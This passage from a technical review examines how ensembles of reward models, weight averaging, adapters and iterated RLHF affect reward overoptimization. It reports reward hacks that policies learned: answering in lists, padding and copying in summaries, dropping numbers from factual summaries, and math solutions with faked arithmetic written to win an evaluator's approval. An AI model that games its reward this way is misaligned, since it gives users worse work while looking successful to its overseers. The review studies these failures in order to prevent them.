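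Later work also suggests why fine-tuning doesn't erase differences in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a Llama network and a Gemma network on the same comparisons with the same settings. They had each model score every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models favored words about love and relationships. When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many weren't enough with a third family, Qwen.

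Llama and Gemma differ in far more than a seed, so the gap between them should be wider than between any two T5 pretrainings. Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues trained their dialogue reward models on only about 22,000 examples, which probably left much of the pretraining's influence in place. The choice of family can also affect accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports large differences in performance from changing only the base model. Changing only the seed avoids this complication, because a pretrain ensemble can't do better simply by including a better network.

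### What averaging gained in best-of-n

The win rate here is the percentage of prompts on which T5-XXL gave the selected response a higher score than a response from the starting policy. Coste and colleagues measured ensembles against single reward models instead, so the two papers' percentages aren't comparable. For the ensemble mean, Eisenstein and colleagues report these win rates:

| Task | Size | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
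|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful dialogue, n = 32 | Base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful dialogue, n = 32 | Large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful dialogue, n = 32 | XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

In every row, the single model does worst and the pretrain ensemble does best. With XL models and Reddit summaries, the single model failed to beat the starting policy on 14.7% of prompts. The fine-tune ensemble cut this to 12.7% and the pretrain ensemble to 10.0%, about a third below the single model's rate. On dialogue, most of the XL gain came from averaging over fine-tuning seeds, and separate pretrainings added only 1.1 points. This fits the scores in the previous subsection, where the fine-tuning seed mattered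 more than the pretraining seed in the same setting.

A developer could also spend the extra computation on one larger reward model. Five large models have about 3.9 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than one XL model. As a pretrain ensemble, they scored almost as high as the XL model on Reddit summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and higher on dialogue (79.2% against 77.9%). Five base models have more parameters than one large model but scored lower on both tasks, by 7 points on Reddit summaries. Averaging weak small reward models is therefore no substitute for using a better one. Pretraining five networks also takes computation that the parameter counts don't reflect, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of theirs for other researchers to use.

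The choice of rule mattered less than it did for Coste and colleagues. With XL pretrain ensembles on Reddit summaries, the mean scored 90.0%, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the worst-case rule 88.3%. With base models, the mean minus one standard deviation did best, at 73.1%. This may be because small reward models make larger individual errors, which makes caution more useful.

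These results all come from mild optimization. The judge's score does not fall as n increases in any of these runs, so the table shows that averaging selects better responses but provides little evidence about whether it prevents overoptimization.

### Loosening the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning took the policies much further from their starting points, and this is where scores fell. The clearest example is dialogue with base-size reward models. The table below shows T5-XXL's scores after a full PPO run at each KL penalty λ. Within each size, optimization pressure increases down the rows.

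| Size | λ | Single reward model | Mean, fine-tune ensemble | Mean, pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Base | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Base | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Large | 0.05 | 1.83 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| Large | 0.025 | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| XL | 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| XL | 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| XL | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

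When the penalty λ was lowered from 0.05 to 0.025 with base models, the judged reward with a single reward model dropped from 1.03 to −0.35, well below the 0.64 that a policy earned under a tight penalty of 0.3. The fine-tune ensemble's mean had protected the policy at 0.05, but the judged reward then dropped slightly more than with a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04. With the pretrain ensemble's mean, it dropped much less, from 1.75 to 1.22, but this is still overoptimization.

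Some of the advantage at equal λ could come from the penalty, which tends to be stronger relative to an averaged reward than to a single model's. Comparing the best score each method reached at any λ avoids this problem, since a stronger penalty could shift the peak to a different λ but shouldn't raise it. With base models, the best scores were 1.43 for a single model, 1.50 for the fine-tune ensemble and 1.75 for the pretrain ensemble. So the fine-tune ensemble mostly allowed a looser penalty, while the pretrain ensemble also produced a better policy. The tested values of λ are widely spaced, though, and a single model might have scored a little higher somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1. Pretrain ensembles also do better in the paper's plots of reward against KL, but those plots show the median.

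With large reward models, only the single model's policy got worse when the researchers loosened the penalty to 0.025. With XL models, the judge's scores for policies trained on either ensemble mean kept rising down to λ = 0.01, the weakest penalty tried, and the single model's policy lost only 0.08 points. A still weaker penalty might have lowered the ensembles' scores, but unlike Coste and colleagues, the researchers didn't run PPO without a penalty.

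Reddit summaries follow a similar pattern with a few irregularities, and separate pretraining made the most difference where the reward models were weakest. With base models, loosening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judged reward for every method, from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single model, from −0.46 to −1.31 with the fine-tune ensemble's mean, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the pretrain ensemble's mean. With large models, the judged reward fell slightly with the fine-tune ensemble's mean but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with the pretrain ensemble's. With XL models, it didn't fall for any method, and the two kinds of ensemble finished almost level, at 2.36 and 2.37.

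These results come from one policy per task, and the choice of policy can change which reward model is best. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained several language models against four public reward models and found that the reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting policy. A stronger policy than PaLM-2-XXS might gain more from the ensemble, or it might find errors that PaLM-2-XXS did not.

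### Why the second judge found more overoptimization

T5-XXL learned from the same human data as the reward models it judged. If the people who provided that data slightly favored longer summaries, T5-XXL and the smaller models may all have learned to reward length. A policy that exploits this would then score higher on both its own reward model and T5-XXL. T5-XXL can detect errors specific to one small model, or to small models in general, but it is likely to miss errors that come from their shared data.

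Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2 Large, which had no exposure to these comparisons, to compare a response from the optimized policy with one from the starting policy for each prompt. They presented each pair in both orders, because language models can favor whichever response comes first, and took the majority of eight sampled verdicts per order. This was expensive, so they did it only for the XL reward models.

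Ensembles also did better than single reward models when PaLM 2 judged the outputs. In best-of-n, the difference was significant on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble was significantly better than the fine-tune ensemble on Reddit summaries, but not on dialogue. In reinforcement learning, the pretrain ensembles achieved equal or higher win rates at a lower KL.

But PaLM 2's judgments also showed more overoptimization than T5-XXL's scores. At the XL size, win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as KL increased, while T5-XXL's scores barely declined. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate a policy's quality. The lack of a decline in the XL rows of the table is therefore weaker evidence against overoptimization than it looks.

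Besides the preference data, T5-XXL shares an architecture and similar pretraining with the other T5 models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues raise a related point about an earlier Anthropic experiment, which measured a policy with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. Both reward models came from networks with the same pretraining data, so the experiment may have understated the problem. PaLM 2 also has its own biases, and although it agreed with human judgment in earlier studies, it may have misjudged heavily optimized responses.

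### Exploits that survive averaging

The paper prints two real replies from the dialogue task that show when averaging works and when it fails. The first is off-topic, and only one member gave it a good score, so the average was low. The second is long-winded and doesn't answer the user, but every member scored it highly, so the average was high.

To find out how common the second kind of failure is, Eisenstein and colleagues read outputs from the optimized policies and looked for habits that had become far more frequent than in the starting policy or the preference data. They found five and tracked each through training with large reward models. They trained one policy on the mean of a pretrain ensemble and others on its individual members to see whether averaging suppressed each habit.

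In dialogue, the policies produced more responses in list format. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected responses. Under the ensemble mean, roughly 50% of the policies' responses were lists.

Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. The first version of the paper by Eisenstein and colleagues reports that the average longest copied passage grew from 28.2 to 49.1 characters. The revised version calls this a doubling, but the increase is about 74%. People had slightly favored longer summaries and more copying in the comparisons, and optimization increased both far beyond anything in the data.

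Factual summaries, by contrast, quickly became shorter, and a smaller share of them contained any number. A summary that makes few specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, so a reward model that measures only consistency will score it well even if it is uninformative. Averaging brought only small gains on this task, and pretraining the ensemble members separately made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that when the reward measures a single property, every reward model leads the policy to the same simple strategy.

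The policies trained on single members changed in the same direction as the policy trained on the mean in length, copying and the two features of factual summaries. The result for lists is less clear. The share of lists reached about 50% under the mean and under three of the five members, which implies that it stayed lower under the other two. Those two members may have given lists a smaller bonus, or their policies may have found some other exploit first. If the two members did score lists lower, a worst-case rule might have prevented the increase in lists. The mean could not, because three strongly biased members are enough to raise the average.

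The origin of the list habit is also unclear. The biases toward length and copying can be traced to the human comparisons, but those comparisons showed no overall preference for lists. Perhaps people preferred lists on some kinds of question and rejected them on others, and the reward models learned only the preference. The bias could also come from pretraining, since all five networks learned from samples of the same web corpus.

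T5-XXL's scores showed no harm from these habits. The list measurements come from the dialogue run with λ = 0.05, where the mean of the large pretrain ensemble earned a judged reward of 2.10, and the score rose to 2.29 when the penalty was loosened further. The Reddit measurements come from λ = 0.01. Of all the penalties tried with that ensemble, this one gave the highest judged reward, and the policy's summaries had doubled in length. If those summaries were worse, the judge had the same bias as the ensemble. Nobody asked people to compare the new summaries with the old ones, so we don't know whether they were. Eisenstein and colleagues call the habits reward hacks because they depart so far from the preference data. This seems a fair description of an assistant that answers half of all messages with a list, or of a news summary without figures, but a longer summary of a Reddit post might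 sometimes be an improvement.

### Extrapolating in the same direction

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the exploits to optimization pushing the policy far from the training data, where the ensemble's members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They cite earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary, where the evidence is mixed and small differences between members change the answer, but can be too confident far from the training data.

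Suppose the summaries in the training comparisons differ in length by a few dozen characters, and five reward models each learn to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points per extra 100 characters. For summaries like these, the bonus is small and may be correct. But a summary with 300 extra characters gets a bonus of between 2.7 and 3.3 points from every model. The models disagree more, but they all still reward the extra length, even though it has become a fault. Subtracting the standard deviation of their scores would remove only a small part of the bonus.

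This also helps reconcile the explanation with a finding that might seem to contradict it. When Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during PPO, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank them, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretrainings. An ensemble is supposed to reveal overoptimization through such disagreement, but these rankings compare only summaries from the same stage of training. If all five are already long, the shared bonus for length raises their scores about equally, and the order depends on the members' individual quirks. The reward models can therefore disagree about which new summary is best while all wrongly scoring the new summaries above the old ones.

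Eisenstein and colleagues expect that other ways of estimating uncertainty could fail in the same way if they ignore how far a response is from the training data. Their example is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions. They suggest instead methods that represent this distance explicitly, such as Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty typically grows as an input moves away from the training examples. They didn't test any of these. Such a method would also need a rule for acting on the distance, since some unfamiliar responses are better than anything in the preference data.

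## Cheaper ensembles, averaged weights and retrained reward models

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much training as a single one, and a developer has to keep all five in memory to score responses during reinforcement learning. To reduce the compute or memory needed, researchers have let the members share most of one network or merged the trained members into a single model. But the more the members have in common, the fewer individual errors averaging can cancel. Developers can also collect new labels on the optimized policy's own responses and retrain the reward model, which can correct an error even when every member of the ensemble makes it.

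### Several heads on one network

A reward model has a large network, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features, and a small output layer, or head, which turns the features into a score. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to build an ensemble of k members. Suppose the network has M parameters and each head has L. The first design uses k separate reward models, which have k(M + L) parameters in total. The second uses one network with k heads, which reduces the total to M + kL. The third also gives each member a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the network's weight matrices unchanged and adds a learned correction to each one. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. With P parameters per adapter, the total is M + kL + kP.

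When the members differ only in their heads, averaging has little to do. If f(x, y) is the list of features and head i computes the score wᵢ · f(x, y), the ensemble mean is

(1/k) Σᵢ wᵢ · f(x, y) = w̄ · f(x, y), where w̄ = (1/k) Σᵢ wᵢ.

Averaging the heads produces a single reward model with a single head. Averaging can smooth out differences between the heads, but any error in the shared features remains. The worst-case rule doesn't reduce to one head, because the lowest score can come from a different head for each response. Adapters also avoid the problem, since they change the features themselves.

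Zhang and colleagues used k = 3, with both the policy and the reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored responses by the ensemble mean and had GPT-4 compare the results with a GPT-3 model's responses. All three designs had higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n, with n between 50 and 200, separate reward models and adapters did best. In PPO, adapters did best, but three separate reward models took too much memory to run, so they could not compare adapters with a full ensemble. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made no significant difference.

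Greater variety may not be the only reason the adapters outperformed the plain heads. Training the adapters alone worked poorly because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the whole network with three heads on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated comparisons, then trained the adapters and heads on human comparisons. Training last on human labels could by itself have improved the adapter ensemble.

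On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn questions, the PPO policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the one trained with plain heads scored 4.20 ± 0.10. The table also lists 4.16 ± 0.14 for an "ensemble of single" reward models, but according to the text this PPO run was not possible, so the row may refer to one reward model. The gaps between the scores are not much larger than the uncertainty. The study shows that averaging can improve responses, but the experiments didn't test whether quality eventually falls under stronger optimization.

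*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* does test this with three heads on one network and the worst-case rule. The policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion, all from the OPT family, and the training data had 25% label noise. Over 15 epochs of PPO, averaged across three seeds, the gold reward rose and then fell with a single reward model. Taking the minimum over the three heads largely prevented the fall and did about as well as an ensemble of three full models. The shared network also needed only one epoch of training, whereas the full ensemble failed to prevent overoptimization unless each member trained for three epochs, or nine in total.

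The researchers preferred the minimum because they considered it simpler and better suited to uncertainty that comes from limited data. They included the mean when they examined calibration, but didn't test it on its own in PPO. Their success with the minimum is little evidence about the mean, since averaging their three heads would have given PPO an ordinary single-headed reward model to exploit.

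### Pushing adapters apart

Adapters can also be too similar, because each learns only a small correction to the same network. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that disagreement in an ordinary adapter ensemble grew quickly as the policy moved from 0 to 50 nats. After that, disagreement barely distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized policies (roughly 50 to 100 nats).

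Their remedy was a term in the training objective that favors different adapters. Adapter n corrects a weight matrix by BₙAₙ, where the r rows of Aₙ determine which directions in the layer's input the adapter responds to. Zhai and colleagues stacked the matrices A₁, …, A_N into one tall matrix A and trained the ensemble to increase

‖A‖\* / ‖A‖_F.

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of A's singular values, which is a proxy for the number of independent directions. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the ratio can't grow just because the weights get larger. If the rows within each adapter are perpendicular and equally long, the ratio is √r when all the adapters are identical and √(Nr) when all their rows are perpendicular. With five adapters, the second value is about 2.2 times the first.

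Adapters that use different directions can still make the same mistakes. If a response's length affects many of the numbers in a layer, each adapter can learn to reward length from a different subset of them. The adapters also aren't trained independently, because Zhai and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the ensemble mean. One adapter can therefore compensate for another's errors, and no single adapter has to fit the comparisons well. This makes the adapters harder to interpret as separate draws from a posterior.

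Five adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached 71.0% accuracy on human comparisons of dialogue, or 72.0% with the diversity term, while one fully fine-tuned reward model reached 68.5%. For summaries, where the reward models had about 350 million parameters, the adapters reached 69.7% with or without the diversity term, and the fully fine-tuned model reached 69.4%. There is no figure for a single adapter, so some of the gain on dialogue could come from using adapters instead of full fine-tuning.

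The better test of averaging is a set of reinforcement learning runs on summarization, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and four seeds. A 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the results. Zhai and colleagues saw significant overoptimization when the policy optimized the mean of the diverse ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the overoptimization and raised the gold reward, even though the proxy reward was lower. They warn that this penalty may also discourage good but unusual responses.

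Averaging five adapters did not prevent overoptimization, even after training had made them more diverse. The paper doesn't establish how much averaging helped, because its main comparison is between the penalized ensemble and one fully fine-tuned reward model. These differ in the kind of fine-tuning, the number of members and the scoring rule.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Another way to avoid running several models is to average their parameters. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained network, then averaged their corresponding weights to make a new model. This model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. To make the original models differ, the researchers varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started some from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run.

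When the members' weights are close together, this is almost the same as averaging their scores. If member i has parameters φ̄ + δᵢ, where φ̄ is the average, its score differs from the averaged model's score by an amount approximately linear in δᵢ. The δᵢ sum to zero, so these differences approximately cancel in the mean. If the members are far apart, the approximation fails and the averaged network may not work at all. Ramé and colleagues note that networks trained from scratch can't usually be combined like this, even if they start from the same random weights. Weight averaging is therefore unsuitable for the pretrain ensembles that did best in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

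Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging also has an advantage over score averaging, because it keeps what all the members learned and discards much of what only a few did. Their argument uses a simplified two-stage network, in which the first stage extracts features from a response and the second weighs them. Each training run either learns feature j, in which case both stages use it, or ignores it. The probability of learning it is pⱼ.

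If we average the scores of many such models, feature j counts for 1 × 1 in the models that learned it and for 0 × 0 in the rest, so its average weight is pⱼ. If we average the parameters, each stage uses the feature at strength pⱼ, and the combined weight is pⱼ × pⱼ. For a response whose correct label is y, either +1 or −1, the scores approach

averaged scores: y · Σⱼ pⱼ |zⱼ|²

averaged weights: y · Σⱼ pⱼ² |zⱼ|²

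where |zⱼ|² is the strength of feature j. A feature that every run learns has full weight either way. A feature that one run in five learns has a weight of 0.2 when we average scores, but only 0.04 when we average parameters. Ramé and colleagues suggest that in a network with L layers the exponent would be L instead of 2.

To memorize a wrong label, a network has to rely on incidental details of the example, and different runs may rely on different details. These details would have a low pⱼ, so weight averaging would mostly remove them.

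By this argument, weight averaging favors features that many runs learn, whether or not they are a good guide to quality. If every run learns to reward length, that bias has p = 1 and keeps its full influence. The influence of a valid but subtle feature that half the runs learn drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Weight averaging can therefore increase the influence of a shared error relative to good features that fewer runs learn. It also departs from the posterior mean, which averages the scores of different hypotheses rather than their parameters.

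To test the argument, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, then compared averaging the weights of two reward models with averaging their scores. The weight average agreed with the swapped labels less often than the score average did, by a few percentage points. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training examples, about equal or better on validation data, and better on summaries from new policies. The theory predicts this pattern, but the effects are small. In the example they plot, every method's accuracy on the new summaries stays between roughly 70.8% and 71.6%.

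Weight averaging didn't remove most of the memorization either. The models in that example agreed with about 45 to 49% of the swapped labels. Their validation accuracy was about 77%, so without memorization they would presumably have agreed with only about 23%.

The differences were larger when the researchers optimized against the reward models. The task was again summarizing Reddit posts, with labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model. The summaries were rated by PaLM-L and by a control reward model that was larger than the proxies and separately pretrained. In best-of-n, with n up to 1,000, averaging the weights of two reward models gave better summaries than averaging their scores, with both clean and corrupted labels. Averaging the weights of six models gave even better summaries.

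During reinforcement learning, the control reward rose and then collapsed. Averaging the weights of more reward models delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Policies trained on the mean score of two reward models still overoptimized early. In comparisons judged by PaLM-L, one policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model beat a policy trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

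To save computing resources, Ramé and colleagues averaged scores over only two models, so the fair comparison is between two weight-averaged models and a two-member ensemble. We don't know how well averaging the scores of six or ten reward models would have worked. In reinforcement learning, weight averaging may also have benefited from a relatively stronger KL penalty, because the researchers used the same penalty for both methods and, in the simplified theory, weight averaging makes scores smaller (pⱼ² is never greater than pⱼ). But weight averaging also did better in best-of-n, which doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Because PaLM-L supplied the training labels, these experiments don't measure errors in the labels themselves.

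### Merging experts inside one reward model

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026; first posted in December 2025) averages parts of a single reward model instead of separately trained models. It starts from a fine-tuned language model and copies its feed-forward layers, which process each word fragment separately, into eight "experts". One expert is always active and has a fixed weight of 0.75. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each word fragment and divides the remaining 0.25 among them. The experts train together on preference data and share the rest of the network, including its attention layers.

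After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts into one feed-forward layer. They keep the permanent expert's weight at 0.75 and learn the other seven weights from 1,000 comparisons. Learning them probably changes little, because the weights start equal and, with a typical optimizer, 200 steps at the paper's learning rate of 0.0001 would barely move them.

The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary reward model and takes about twice as long to train, while an ensemble of four takes four times as long to train and to run. In PPO with reward models built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, merged models trained with four or six active experts generally led to higher gold rewards than an ensemble mean, the two conservative rules or an average of three models' weights. With two active experts, the gold reward was sometimes lower than with the ensemble mean. Gold rewards with the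 merged models also fell after peaking but stayed well above those with a single reward model.

Fu and Xue then had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare responses from the final policies. The table shows how often the policy trained with the merged model won, tied or lost against policies trained with a four-member ensemble.

| Rule used to train the opposing policy | Four active experts: win / tie / loss | Six active experts: win / tie / loss |
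|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | 11.8% / 71.1% / 17.1% | 22.0% / 60.4% / 17.6% |
| Worst case | 27.0% / 63.4% / 9.6% | 28.3% / 60.2% / 11.5% |
| Variance-penalized | 16.5% / 73.9% / 9.6% | 23.9% / 62.4% / 13.7% |

The merged models did worst against the ensemble mean. The one with four active experts lost to it, and the one with six won only narrowly. This suggests that the mean did better than the conservative rules, the reverse of what Coste and colleagues found in PPO. The evidence is indirect and the paper gives no margins of error for these percentages, so the reversal may not be real. The comparison does not include weight averaging.

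The baselines are also a little suspicious. On comparisons of helpful dialogue, a single TinyLlama reward model was only 44.6% accurate, which is worse than guessing, even though it was trained on comparisons from the same dataset. The ensemble mean was 55.0% accurate, and the merged model with six active experts was 57.6% accurate. Another limitation is that the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, as T5-XXL was in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

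### Collecting new labels between rounds

Unlike these designs, iterated RLHF adds information about the responses that an optimized policy produces. After each round of optimization, people compare responses from the new policy, and the developers use the comparisons to train a new reward model and optimize again. If the first reward model overrated some habit, the new comparisons can reveal the mistake.

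Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and the gold model that Coste and colleagues used. Each round added 1,000 comparisons. They ran 6,000 PPO steps per round with a KL weight of 0.0001, which let the policy move very far from its starting point. They repeated most experiments with eight seeds.

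They tried several ways to use the results of earlier rounds:

- train a reward model on the newest comparisons and ignore the rest
- train one reward model on all the comparisons so far
- train one reward model on a sample from all rounds, with the total kept at 1,000
- average the scores of the reward models from every round
- use the lowest of those scores
- average the weights of those reward models

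In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, every way of combining the comparisons kept it positive, even at high KL. With 70-million-parameter reward models, training on all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The ensemble mean did not do significantly better than the newest reward model alone. Averaging weights gave similar results, except for some differences at moderate KL.

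This is probably because the ensemble keeps old mistakes. Suppose the first reward model overrates a certain kind of empty answer by four points, and later models, trained on such answers, score them correctly. The ensemble's mean still overrates these answers by two points in the second round, when it has two models, and by one point in the fourth. Used alone, the newest model would not overrate them, but it was trained on fewer comparisons overall and may make other mistakes.

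This also makes the ensemble a poor approximation of a posterior mean. A Bayesian agent would condition on all the comparisons at once, as training on the combined data is meant to do, rather than average its current beliefs with those it held before the new evidence.

With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, both the ensemble mean and the worst-case rule improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to training on all the comparisons. Perhaps the early reward models were accurate enough at this size to be worth keeping. But 160 million parameters is still tiny by the standards of late 2026, and results from two sizes can't show whether the improvement would continue with larger models.

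The amount of data probably matters as well. By the fourth round, the combined dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while each member of the ensemble had trained on only 1,000. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed roughly 2,000 to learn much. The smaller sample drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, which suggests that quantity explains much of the combined dataset's advantage.

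Some overoptimization remained after four rounds of new labels, and most methods improved little after the third. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their distributions. In every round, the two distributions diverged again at high KL, even when their averages looked similar. Retraining may never fully stabilize, because a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy, whose responses then require another change to the reward model.

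The policy's starting point in each round also matters. The best results came from restarting from the original fine-tuned model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, using the sample from all rounds, it overoptimized again in the second round. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a better reward model.

None of these experiments included the most direct test of a plain ensemble under iterated RLHF, which is to train several reward models with different seeds on all the comparisons and average them. Each member of Wolf and colleagues' ensemble came from a different round and was trained on different data. We therefore can't tell how much averaging would add once new labels have corrected some of the shared errors.

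## Averaging evaluators from different model families

Even in the most varied ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, all five members had the same architecture, web corpus and human comparisons. Evaluators from different developers differ in more ways, so their mistakes might overlap less. Some evaluators in this section are reward models trained on comparisons. Others are general language models that researchers prompt for a verdict without training them for the task. A prompted evaluator doesn't learn the biases of one preference dataset, but it can have other weaknesses, such as a tendency to agree with confident claims.

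### Training for a "Yes" from four models

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve problems from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. An evaluator received each problem and solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes". The paper tracked accuracy using the true answers, which played no part in this reward. It therefore has an exact measure of success, whereas most of the earlier experiments relied on a gold reward model.

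At first the policy acted as its own evaluator, using its latest parameters. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short run, and over six trials it stayed close to that of a policy rewarded for matching the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise.

The solutions had become formulaic. They repeated the final answer or insisted that it was "the only logical conclusion". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and wants to know how much more to buy to reach the $18 minimum for free delivery. The policy answered 12 before calculating anything, put the order total at $18, and then wrote "18 - 18 + 12 = 12".

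Rentschler and Roberts next tried four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The models come from different developers, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = (1/4) Σⱼ log pⱼ("Yes" | x, y).

The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The ensemble's reward kept rising as accuracy fell, because the policy again found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded. The researchers plot the collapse but don't give numbers for when it began or how far accuracy fell, and they don't claim that the ensemble delayed it.

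Averaging log-probabilities is already a fairly cautious rule, which makes this result worse for averaging than it may look. Suppose three evaluators give a solution a 90% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, while all four give another solution 60%. The first solution has the higher average probability, at 68%, but the second gets more reward because its average log-probability is −0.51, compared with −1.23 for the first. A single very low probability greatly reduces a solution's reward, yet the policy still found wrong solutions that scored well.

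The rule also only loosely approximates a posterior mean. If each evaluator's probability represents one hypothesis about whether a solution is correct, the expected chance that it is correct is the average of the probabilities, not of their logarithms.

Some features of the experiment may have made this ensemble weaker than an ensemble of four model families could be. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself. Another, SmolLM3, had already proved exploitable in a shorter run as the only evaluator, with accuracy peaking and then declining. The researchers also averaged the four sets of log-probabilities without first putting them on a common scale.

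The training objective also had no KL penalty. Coste and colleagues found that the ensemble mean did best with a fairly strong penalty when labels were noisy, and a penalty might have prevented the collapse here. All four evaluators are weak by the standards of late 2026. Better ones would presumably have detected that the arithmetic in the delivery problem was nonsense.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding three evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable over the long run. With 1%, it fell only slightly. An evaluator that can see the correct answer should give a wrong solution a very low probability of "Yes", and because the logarithm of that probability has no lower limit, even a rare failure of this kind carries a large penalty. As in iterated RLHF, the improvement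 came from outside information, which a larger panel of models doesn't supply.

### Choosing among 32 answers

Afrin and Shihab tested milder optimization. Their five evaluators, which they call judges, are trained reward models. Three are built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. In their first audit, SmolLM2 and a small Qwen model wrote the responses, and they used the scores of a separate Llama-based reward model as a proxy for true quality.

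Afrin and Shihab measured how much the errors overlapped by calculating an effective number of members, which is the number of members with independent errors whose mean would be equally accurate. This number was 1.09 to 1.16 for pairs of DeBERTa models. For four models from all three families, it was 1.56 on SmolLM2's responses and 1.49 on Qwen's. Adding families helped, but averaging the four models still lacked most of the benefit expected from four members with independent errors.

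Averaging the four models reduced overstatement, the amount by which the selected response's score exceeds its quality, more than it improved the selected responses. When the best of 32 responses was selected, overstatement for SmolLM2 fell from 1.19 with one DeBERTa model to 0.80 with the four-model mean. For Qwen, it fell from 1.27 to 0.69. The selected responses' shortfall from the best available response fell by 10% for SmolLM2 and 16% for Qwen, and one of the DeBERTa pairs matched the four-model result for Qwen.

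The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because any noise in the Llama model's scores looks like an error that all the judges share. For SmolLM2's responses, the judges' errors had an average variance of about 1.70, and the error of their mean had a variance of 1.09. If noise in the Llama model's scores contributed 0.5 to both, the effective number of judges would be 2.0. Noise on that scale is plausible, since Afrin and Shihab found that the rank correlation between a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model's scores was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

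Their second audit avoids this problem by using GSM8K's true answers. SmolLM2-360M wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 problems. The researchers used 200 problems for fitting and calibration and 120 for testing. They formed every possible panel from the five judges, so they could compare the full panel with the average single judge instead of with one judge picked arbitrarily.

The fraction of selected answers that were correct was 0.028 higher with the five-judge mean than with single judges (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). That is about three problems out of 120, and the interval barely excludes zero. The five-judge mean also reduced overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139).

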